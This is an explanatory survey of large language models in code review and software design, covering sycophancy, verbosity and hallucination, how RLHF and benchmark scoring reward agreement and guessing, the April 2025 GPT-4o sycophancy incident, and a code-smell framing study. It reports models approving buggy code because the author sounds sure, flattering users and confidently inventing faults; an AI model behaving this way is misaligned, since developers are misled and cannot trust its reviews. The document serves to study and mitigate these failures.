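# Weaknesses of large language models in software design and code review: sycophantic agreement, verbosity and hallucination

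## Code review, software design and how a model's errors are counted

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to formal inspections with meetings and prescribed roles. In the lighter modern version, a few reviewers read the change when they have time and write comments next to the code.

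Large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short) now do some code review, propose designs and write much of the code that others review. They are programs that learn from text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to follow instructions. Researchers have extensively studied three patterns in the mistakes models make in these tasks. Models agree too readily with the person they are working with (sycophancy), write too much (verbosity), and make false statements (hallucination).

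### From diff to verdict

A programmer who has finished a change submits it as a pull request, which contains a title, the programmer's own description of the change, and the diff, a list of the lines added and removed. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the review into steps. First, someone decides which changes to review soonest. The reviewer then gathers background, such as the affected files, related issues and the history of the code, and reads the diff for faulty logic, breaches of the project's standards and new risks. The reviewer sends comments to the programmer and decides whether the change should be merged into the main program or revised. A revised change is reviewed again, usually after automated tests have run.

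Reviewers need the description of a change because a diff rarely shows what its author was trying to do. But the description is written by someone with an interest in the change, and the code may not do what it claims.

Reviewers look at design as well as bugs. A design decision is a choice between several ways of building something, which may all work today but make different things easy or hard later. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small real example from the open-source program PostHog. A change added a field that stores a list of column names, with a limit of 200 characters, and a human reviewer wanted a type of field with no limit. The program runs either way, and the choice matters only once somebody has very long names to store.

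### Where models take part

The oldest arrangement is the chat assistant, where a developer pastes in code or sketches a plan and asks for an opinion. The model has only the information the developer chose to include.

An automatic reviewer needs no such request. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tool usually starts when someone opens a pull request, collects the changed lines, the surrounding code and sometimes a map of which files depend on which, and passes all this to a model. Some tools then filter the findings or rank them by severity before posting them as comments. These products change quickly. According to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), Copilot's reviewer now runs a broader set of command-line tools to check the code, and closes its own comments once the author has dealt with them. A later GitHub announcement, *Copilot code review*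 (2026), describes a new setting that matches the depth of review to each pull request. By December, according to Pogorelec's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), there was a tier in which eight AI reviewers examine the same change and the product merges their findings.

A coding agent is a model inside software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) lists Devin, OpenAI Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code among the agents that open their own pull requests. Some of these products also review code, so models can now write and review the same change.

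### The three weaknesses

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user appears to want or believe, at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement. Suppose a developer writes, "I've made this counter safe for several threads to use at once, looks good?", but the counter has no lock and will lose updates. A model that approves it because the developer sounds sure is being sycophantic.

Verbosity is prose or code that is longer than its useful content requires. For example, a developer asks a model to correct one comparison operator, and the model rewrites the whole function, adds logging, and explains the result in four paragraphs.

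A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the code, the documents or the world. A typical example in code review is a warning that a division will crash when the count is zero, although the line above already exits the function in that case. A model writing code may also import a package that does not exist.

Researchers more or less agree about the last two terms, at least in outline. The first is another matter. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, read 70 papers on the subject and sorted the behaviours in them along two lines. A model can defer to the user's position (a claim, an opinion) or to the user as a person (their abilities, their feelings), and it can do either openly or by subtler means such as tone and omission. Carried over to code review, with invented examples, the scheme looks like this:

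| | Toward the user's position | Toward the user as a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | Agrees that the unlocked counter is safe | Calls an ordinary design brilliant |
| **Implicit** | Reviews the change without questioning a false premise in its description | Leaves out a serious criticism so as not to discourage a beginner |

Ye and colleagues split the positions column into verifiable and subjective positions, and the persons column into traits and emotions. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with explicit agreement on verifiable matters, and only one dealt with implicit deference to a user's traits.

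They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all (94.3%) called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was .184, on a scale where 1 would mean that any two experts rate alike. The average over all 106 was very stable (.960), so there is a shared ordering of the behaviours, but individual researchers may draw the line in quite different places. Deference to a position scored about the same whether explicit (1.13) or implicit (1.20). Deference to a person scored 1.15 when explicit but only 0.14, close to neutral, when implicit.

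That last figure is hard to apply to code review, because the near-neutral group includes leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings. A reviewer that doesn't report a fault fails at its job, and the fault gets merged however the experts classify the omission.

The disagreement also affects measurements. Ye and colleagues point to two sycophancy benchmarks: SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, and ELEPHANT, which tests how far it validates people who ask for personal advice. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. A good score on a general sycophancy test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will review code, unless the test resembled a code review.

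### Four outcomes, two measures

When a reviewer either flags or accepts a code change, there are four possible outcomes. The reviewer can catch a real defect, accept correct code, raise a false alarm by reporting a fault the code does not have, or miss a defect. Some papers, including *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), call the two errors false rejection and false acceptance. The common term "false positive" is best avoided here because papers disagree about whether "positive" means a reported fault or an approved change.

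Take 100 changes, 20 of them defective. A reviewer flags 50 and catches 18 of the defective ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defective** | 18 caught | 2 missed defects | 20 |
| **Correct** | 32 false alarms | 48 rightly accepted | 80 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, here 18 out of 50, or 36%. This reviewer finds nearly all the real faults, but almost two of every three flags are false and waste the author's time.

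Neither precision nor recall means much alone. If 20 of 100 changes contain defects, a reviewer that flags every change has 100% recall but only 20% precision. Plain accuracy can also mislead, because a reviewer that accepts every change is right 80% of the time but finds no defects.

Precision also depends on how common defects are. The reviewer in the table flags 90% of defective changes and 40% of correct ones (32 of 80). If those rates stay fixed, 100 changes from a test set where half are defective yield 45 catches and 20 false alarms, a precision of 69%. In a careful team where only 5% of changes are defective, 1,000 changes yield 45 catches and 380 false alarms, and precision drops to about 11%. A precision figure from a balanced test set therefore overstates how precise a tool will be on a project with few bugs.

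Real reviews consist of comments, and a reviewer can flag a defective change for a reason unrelated to the defect, so many researchers match individual findings against known faults. Yang and colleagues use recall@k, the share of tasks in which the known bug appears among the reviewer's top k findings. A small k represents a developer who will read only a few comments.

### Who decides what is a defect

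All these figures require knowing which changes are defective and how. Researchers call this knowledge the ground truth, and they get it mainly by planting bugs, running tests, or collecting human reviewers' comments.

The most direct way to know which errors a reviewer should find is to plant them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of models that check work by other models, inserted five errors into each of 30 artifacts and recorded the place, original text, severity and correct answer for each error. This gives a complete list of the planted errors, but the artifacts may already have contained others, as the paper acknowledges. A reviewer that finds one of those gets no credit, and under strict scoring the finding counts as a false alarm. Planted bugs may also differ from the ones that people and models produce by accident.

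Tests are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. If a sound test fails, it shows a fault in the code, regardless of anyone's opinion. But tests check only some of what the code does, so a change can pass every test and still write passwords to a log file. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* notes that many real reviews have no comprehensive tests or formal specification, only the code and a requirement in ordinary language.

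Most benchmarks rely on human review comments, which are plentiful because open-source projects have accumulated them for years. Early benchmarks scored a model by how closely its wording resembled the human's, which can fail badly. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a human reviewer and OpenAI's Codex both warned that a change to a Telegram library looked inside a list before checking that its rows were also lists. The two comments still scored 0 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping word sequences that here ran from 0 to 100.

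The human review comments used as a reference have flaws that better matching does not fix. Some are questions or matters of taste. Yang and colleagues note that code authors accept some nitpicks for social reasons, and that human reviewers overlook valid points, so a model can lose marks for finding a bug the human missed.

Zhang and colleagues tried to combine the last two sources by turning human comments into tests. A tool reviews the change, a separate coding agent revises the code according to that review, and the test then checks whether the human's concern has been resolved. In March 2026, all the review tools they tried, taken together, solved only about 40% of the tasks. The tests depend on the human reviewer's judgement, however, as the PostHog case illustrates. The reviewer worried that three column names of 60 characters would use up the space. In the line as printed in the paper,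 the limit of 200 applies to each name separately, so three such names would fit. Claude Code described the problem more accurately, warning that a single very long name might exceed the limit, and suggested raising or documenting the limit. It failed because the test checked for the unlimited field type that the human had asked for. That type may be the better design, but the score measures agreement with one reviewer, whose stated reason appears to be mistaken.

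Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, CRBugBench, differently. They searched the history of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, either during the original review or after the merge. For bugs fixed after the merge, they traced the lines changed by the fix back to the pull request that had introduced the bug. When they checked 40 of the resulting bugs by hand, 37 were real and detectable. The best agent's top five findings included 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found afterwards. The ground truth is probably the most convincing among these benchmarks, but CRBugBench measures only recall, so an agent that listed the right bug along with four imaginary ones would still get a full score.

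*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) separately reports how often a reviewer finds the one known defect in each pull request and what share of all its comments are useful. A language model, called an LLM judge, decides which comments are useful, so its errors affect the second measure.

Developers' reactions offer a rougher check. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and Thongtanunam (2026) paired 31,073 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit with the developers' responses, and found that developers rejected 56.3% and accepted 36.4%. People reject true findings because they are short of time, and accept trivial ones because agreeing is quicker than arguing, so the rejection rate is not a false-alarm rate.

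### How long a result lasts

Even a careful measurement describes only the models tested, and those go out of use fast. To learn how much this matters, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the set-ups behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, on subjects from sycophancy to cultural bias. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in the size of the effect by model release date and estimated how much of the effect remained at the end of September 2026.

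They express the answer as a relative effect size, e, which is 1 if the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 if it is gone. A finding counts as expired when e is 0.2 or less. For instance, if a paper reported a drop of 50 percentage points and the trend now stands at 8, e is 0.16 and the finding has expired, though a drop of 8 points might still matter to some people.

By this measure, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had grown stronger. Most had faded or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication. The 50 are well-known claims, not a random sample, so the 44% is not an estimate for the average paper. Each finding was judged by its trend across the panel, so an expired effect can still be strong in a particular model, which may be the one a team is using.

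Recent papers can report results from old models, which makes the problem worse. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) discusses an April 2026 paper which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. According to that paper's methods section, every AI answer came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The names of the models tested are therefore a better guide to the age of a paper's evidence than its publication date.

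On CRBugBench, a code review benchmark, the best result rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between the models of February and July 2026. A recall figure from 2024 therefore describes the models of that year, not current ones. The design of an old experiment tends to stay useful longer than its results, since anyone can run it again on a new model.

Some effects have held steady and three have grown, so it would still be a mistake to discount every old result by the same amount. Recent results also don't carry over to every setting. When Yang and colleagues moved their agents from open-source projects to a large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there could not be recognised from the diff alone.

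## How training rewards agreement, length and guessing

Developers first train a language model on text (pretraining), then train it further (post-training). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts post-training by training the model on good example answers from people or existing models (supervised fine-tuning). It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

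A model's habits therefore depend partly on what scores well. Agreement, length and confident guessing can all score well for reasons that have little to do with correctness, though the evidence is much stronger for agreement and guessing than for length.

### From people's choices to a changed model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's choices. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Suppose a developer submits a change with a bug and asks for an opinion, and the two answers are "looks good" and "there is a bug".

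People can't rate every answer that the training produces, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a number. They fit it so that the gap between two numbers predicts how often raters choose one answer over the other. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

share of raters choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Equal rewards mean a 50% share. A gap of 0.5 means 62%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

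The last step trains the language model towards high reward while holding it near its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as the average reward minus a penalty for distance from the starting model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability and grows as they drift apart. A number β sets the price of that distance, so a small β allows a large change. For any one prompt, this problem has an exact solution:

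new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means that one then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so in their version the exponent is β times the reward.)

Suppose the starting model answers "looks good" 30% of the time and "there is a bug" 70% of the time, and "looks good" has a reward advantage of 0.5. With β = 0.25, the exponent is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, and exp(2) is about 7.39. The weights become 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 for "looks good" and 0.7 for "there is a bug", so the trained model answers "looks good" 2.22 / 2.92, or about 76%, of the time. A reward model learns a gap of 0.5 from raters who choose "looks good" 62% of the time. A fairly mild preference among raters is therefore enough to move the model from usually reporting the bug to usually approving the code.

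The result depends heavily on β and on the starting model:

| "Looks good" before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.25 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 60% |

If a model almost never approves the bug, training changes it little unless the optimisation is strong. Real training only approximates the formula, because reward models learn from limited data and optimisation stops early.

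Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through a method called best-of-N, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model answers "looks good" 30% of the time and "there is a bug" the rest of the time. If the reward model always scores "looks good" higher, keeping the best of four answers raises its share to 76%, since 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. Researchers like best-of-N because it takes little compute to show which answers a reward model favors.

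### Do raters reward agreement?

The formula strengthens whatever the reward favours, and in one study human raters tended to favour answers that agreed with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published preference data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or less assertive, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

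They also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. The test favored the agreeing answers, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts.

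Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling made the model less likely to repeat a user's mistaken attribution of a poem, while reinforcement learning made it more likely to. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning. All these models are from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are dated, but later work has had to explain the same mixed pattern.

Shapira and colleagues explain it by analysing each prompt separately. Under weak optimisation, agreement with a false claim rises if answers that agree have a higher average reward than answers that correct the claim, and falls if they have a lower one. Under strong optimisation, the change depends instead on the average of exp(reward / β), which a few very high-scoring answers can dominate.

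For instance, suppose every bug report scores 0. Nine in ten approvals are curt and score −0.2, while one in ten is warm and well written and scores 1. Approvals then score slightly worse on average (−0.08), so light training makes them rarer. Stronger training, with β = 0.25, favors the warm approvals so heavily that the total share of approvals rises from 30% to about 72%. A reward model that prefers bug reports on average can therefore still make approvals more common when training is strong.

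To measure how common the problem is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling then raised agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the rest, as predicted. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the questions covered trivia and common misconceptions, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for code.

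Newer evidence about raters weakens the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They used a language model to grade three collections of human preferences for how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The figures below give the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

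| User's claim | HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three collections. In HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had sampled, the preference for agreement is weaker on the invalid moral claims than on the valid ones. In Chatbot Arena, it is much stronger on the invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these collections, so they measured the incentive but not its effect. As the worked example shows, a small average preference can still have a large effect if the optimisation is strong.

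Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to choose the answer that agrees with it. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this, since its voters are ordinary users judging answers in their own chats, but the three collections differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, it applies directly to coding assistants, because the person who clicks thumbs-up on a review is often the person who wrote the code.

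Replacing the raters with an LLM judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 pleasant-sounding values. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against each rubric and against one that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time under the rubrics for these values and 36.9% under the opposite ones. The researchers picked these values because they expected them to cause problems, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can increase inappropriate agreement, at least slightly, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

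### What is there before post-training

Some of the sycophancy blamed on preference training may start earlier. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 saved versions, from early pretraining to release. They showed each version a short moral story and wrote its first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable". A user then stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the verdict flipped after the opinion than after the remark.

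Most of the models already tended to give way before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, the gap jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps when its developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, the gap stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 models, post-training as a whole changed the gap by a median of 11 points, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

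Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions a model gave way on. Many of these models were trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between responses without a separate reward model. The version saved straight after that step predicted most of the released model's pattern. For Tülu-3 8B, using that version as the predictor removed 85% of the prediction error that remained after allowing for verdicts that flip without pressure, while using another model built from the same base removed only 19%. Two models with the same base and similar average scores can therefore give way on quite different questions, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other. The study used moral stories and factual claims and counted a flip whether the planted verdict was right or wrong, so its percentages are not error rates for code review.

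*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that SimPO, another method of learning from preferences, increased sycophantic failures in mathematical reasoning. GPT-5.2 at high effort behaved sycophantically on 36% of made-up problems that contradicted themselves. These results are compatible with Huang and Cai's finding that some training routes increased sycophancy. Together, the studies suggest that preference training can create or strengthen sycophancy, but that it is not the only source and its effect depends on how the training is done.

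*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) examined whether sycophancy is one habit inside the model. It used simple facts and sums that the models could answer correctly when asked neutrally. A user might claim that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model might agree, correct the user, or add praise such as "You are brilliant". The researchers recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, and took the average difference between answers with and without each behaviour. This gave them one direction for agreement with false claims, another for agreement with true claims, and a third for praise.

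In the early layers of the network, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout the network. Adding one of these directions to the activations strongly changed the matching behaviour but barely affected the other two. Results were similar in several open models.

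The distinction between true and false agreement is surprising because the two can look the same. The separate direction for praise is probably more important to a team choosing a code reviewer. A company could train a model to stop giving compliments and leave it just as willing to approve a bug, so a businesslike tone is not evidence of independent judgement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

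The best-known case of training making a model sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT between 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

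OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is plausible and fits the theory well, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time.

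OpenAI's account of the review before launch is more reliable, since it describes what people at the company did. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. Users' approval was both part of the training reward and a test of the result, so the review could miss a bias towards pleasing people. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch.

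Personal information about the user in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph user profile just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so newer models are not necessarily affected as much.

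### Length

The same arithmetic would apply to length if raters leaned even slightly towards longer answers. Suppose each extra paragraph adds 0.1 to the reward, which corresponds to raters choosing an answer that is one paragraph longer 52.5% of the time. Few raters would notice that preference in themselves. Five extra paragraphs would then add 0.5 to the reward, and with β = 0.25, training would multiply the model's odds of giving the longer answer by 7.4.

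This calculation assumes a preference for length, and there is less evidence for that than for a preference for agreement. The Claude 2 reward model from 2023 scored corrections much higher when they came with explanations, but explanations add useful content as well as length, so the result can't separate the two effects. LLM judges may also contribute to wordiness. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A model trained on those marks would be rewarded for writing more. How far this explains the wordiness of current coding tools is uncertain, since their reward models are mostly private.

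### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), explains hallucination in two parts. The first concerns pretraining. A pretrained model can be used to sort statements into valid and invalid ones by checking whether it gives each a high enough probability. The paper proves that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice its error rate on this sorting task, minus correction terms that are often small. If the model can't tell a true statement from a plausible false one, it will generate false ones too, even if its training data contained no mistakes.

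Models have the most difficulty telling true from false when facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling from many examples, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In programming, the syntax of a loop is like spelling, while the name of an option in a little-used library is more like a birthday. This comparison is an inference, but it suggests that models will make more mistakes with such names than with basic syntax.

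The other half of the argument is that post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" but doesn't do so enough because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and "I don't know" scores none, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. A guess then earns on average

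p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Take a reviewer with a 60% chance of being right about a suspected bug. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and reporting the bug earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the same report earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the reviewer should say that it isn't sure.

The 2026 paper shows how much the scoring rule matters, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

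| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the question included a note that only correct answers count and an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Much of the apparent difference in knowledge therefore came from o4-mini's greater willingness to guess.

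Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who cared about the accuracy ranking would therefore have rejected the remedy. When the question included the scoring rule, the remedy improved scores at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four models were still not cautious enough when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

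The mathematics is sound, and the bias in scoring is easy to check. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the team examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The link between benchmarks and the behaviour of released models is an inference. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument is that developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, and so favour guessing.

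Human raters may also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which would train a reward model to score a confident invention above an admission of ignorance. But RLHF has also reduced some kinds of falsehood, including common misconceptions.

### When the reward is a test

For code, developers can replace the rater with a program. The model writes a patch, a computer runs the tests, and the reward depends on whether they pass. Shapira and colleagues sharply distinguish this from preference-based training. A reward from tests favours bad code only when the tests are badly specified, but a reward from preferences can favour bad answers even when the reward model has learned exactly what people chose.

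Rewarding a model for passing tests should weaken the incentive to agree, because praising the developer won't make a failing test pass. But tests alone don't discourage guessing. SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real programming problems, gives a patch that fails its tests the same score as an honest statement that the model could not find the cause. If training uses the same rule, a patch with a 20% chance of passing scores 0.2 on average, while the honest statement scores 0. The rule doesn't discourage length either, since a passing patch of 50 lines scores the same as a passing patch of five. These are inferences from how the reward works. Confirming them would take an experiment that trains the same coding model with and without these rules, and none of the work described here does that.

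Design is harder to reward with tests, because two designs can both pass every test. The column-name field in PostHog, for example, worked with or without a length limit. OpenAI's account of its training lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the qualities its reward signals are meant to capture. Only differences in total reward matter in the formula, so if both designs pass the tests, whatever people or judges prefer decides the outcome.

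In the earlier example, suppose raters still give "looks good" an advantage of 0.5, but an automatic check now adds 1 point for correctly reporting a bug. The total advantage of "looks good" becomes −0.5, and with β = 0.25 its share falls from 30% to about 5%. For a doubtful design that no test can fail, the check adds nothing, and the raters' preference raises the share from 30% to 76%. A model trained this way could become strict about bugs and lenient about design. Finding out whether real models do this requires testing them on design review as well as on finding bugs.

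## Judging code by what its author says about it

Most reviews start with someone's account of the code, such as a pull request description or a developer's chat message saying that the function is tested and ready to merge. Researchers call it a framing effect when such an account changes the verdict on the same code. The simplest case is a single request and answer, before anyone has objected to the verdict.

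To measure the effect, researchers send a model the same code several times. One request is neutral, such as "Please review this change." The others add a leading remark, such as "I've tested this and it's clean." The code, model and answer format stay fixed, so the remark is the likely cause of any systematic change in the verdict. One changed verdict proves little, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. The test set also needs both good and faulty code.

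### The code smell study

A code smell is a sign of poor design that makes a program harder to maintain, even if the program works. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested whether leading remarks stop a model from reporting four smells: Blob (a class that does too many jobs), Data Class (a class that stores data and does little else), Feature Envy (a method that mostly uses another class's data) and Long Method. No test fails because of a smell, so a model might be lenient in this kind of design judgement.

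They took 175 code samples for each smell from a labelled dataset called MLCQ. Roughly 18% of the samples had the smell. Two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rated its severity as none, minor, major or critical. The neutral prompt simply asked for a rating. Each of three leading prompts gave a different reason to think the code was clean:

- the developer was "100% confident" that it was
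- a static analysis tool, which checks code without running it, had found nothing
- the code followed the SOLID principles, a well-known set of rules for object-oriented design.

As a remedy, Fahad and colleagues tried an evidence-guided prompt. It quotes the developer's remark under a warning to treat it as an unverified claim. The model then works through a checklist of signs of the smell and derives the severity from how many it finds. No signs means "none", for instance, and two or more clear signs mean "major". The results for Qwen were:

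| Smell | Verdict changed: leading prompts | Verdict changed: evidence-guided | Agreed that code was clean: leading prompts | Agreed that code was clean: evidence-guided | Recall: leading prompts | Recall: evidence-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 47–51% | 16% | 90–95% | 43% | 3–6% | 56% |
| Feature Envy | 73% | 20% | 100% | 45% | 0% | 39% |
| Data Class | 62–64% | 46% | 89–95% | 23% | 2–4% | 35% |
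| Long Method | 41–53% | 27% | 83–100% | 69% | 0–33% | 63% |

Llama similarly agreed that the code was clean 79–99% of the time under the leading prompts and 21–61% under the evidence-guided one. The supposed result from the static analysis tool was the most misleading overall. The paper's text gives the remaining rate of changed verdicts as 12–26%, but its table shows 41–46% for Data Class.

The models' explanations showed little sign of deference to claims about the code. On Feature Envy, Qwen accepted the SOLID claim every time, but about 98% of the wording that the researchers classified in its explanations was technical and less than 1% expressed agreement. These explanations would have looked to a developer like an analysis of the code.

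These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary description. All three leading prompts also told or asked the model to answer "none", so a model that complied was partly following an instruction. The paper calls the agreement figure a "False Alignment Rate" and defines it as incorrect agreements divided by all leading prompts. But if only 18% of the samples had a smell, incorrect agreements can't exceed about 18%, so the published rates of 80–100% must also include the many cases where the code was clean.

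The remedy is promising but hard to interpret, because the experiment doesn't separate its four changes: moving the remark out of the instructions, labelling it as unverified, adding a checklist and supplying a scoring rule. It also worked unevenly. Qwen's precision on Data Class was only 18%, about what it would get by flagging samples at random. Llama's recall on Long Method was 56% with the evidence-guided prompt and 58% with the SOLID claim, so there was nothing to repair.

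### Fewer flags or worse judgement?

Recall can drop because the reviewer has become less willing to flag anything or because it has become worse at telling good code from bad. Distinguishing these causes also requires the false-alarm rate, the share of correct changes that the reviewer flags. Recall minus the false-alarm rate is a simple measure of discrimination, with 100 points for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that flags at random.

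Suppose two reviewers perform equally well under neutral wording, and both then read that the code is clean:

| | Defective changes flagged | Correct changes flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers, neutral wording | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
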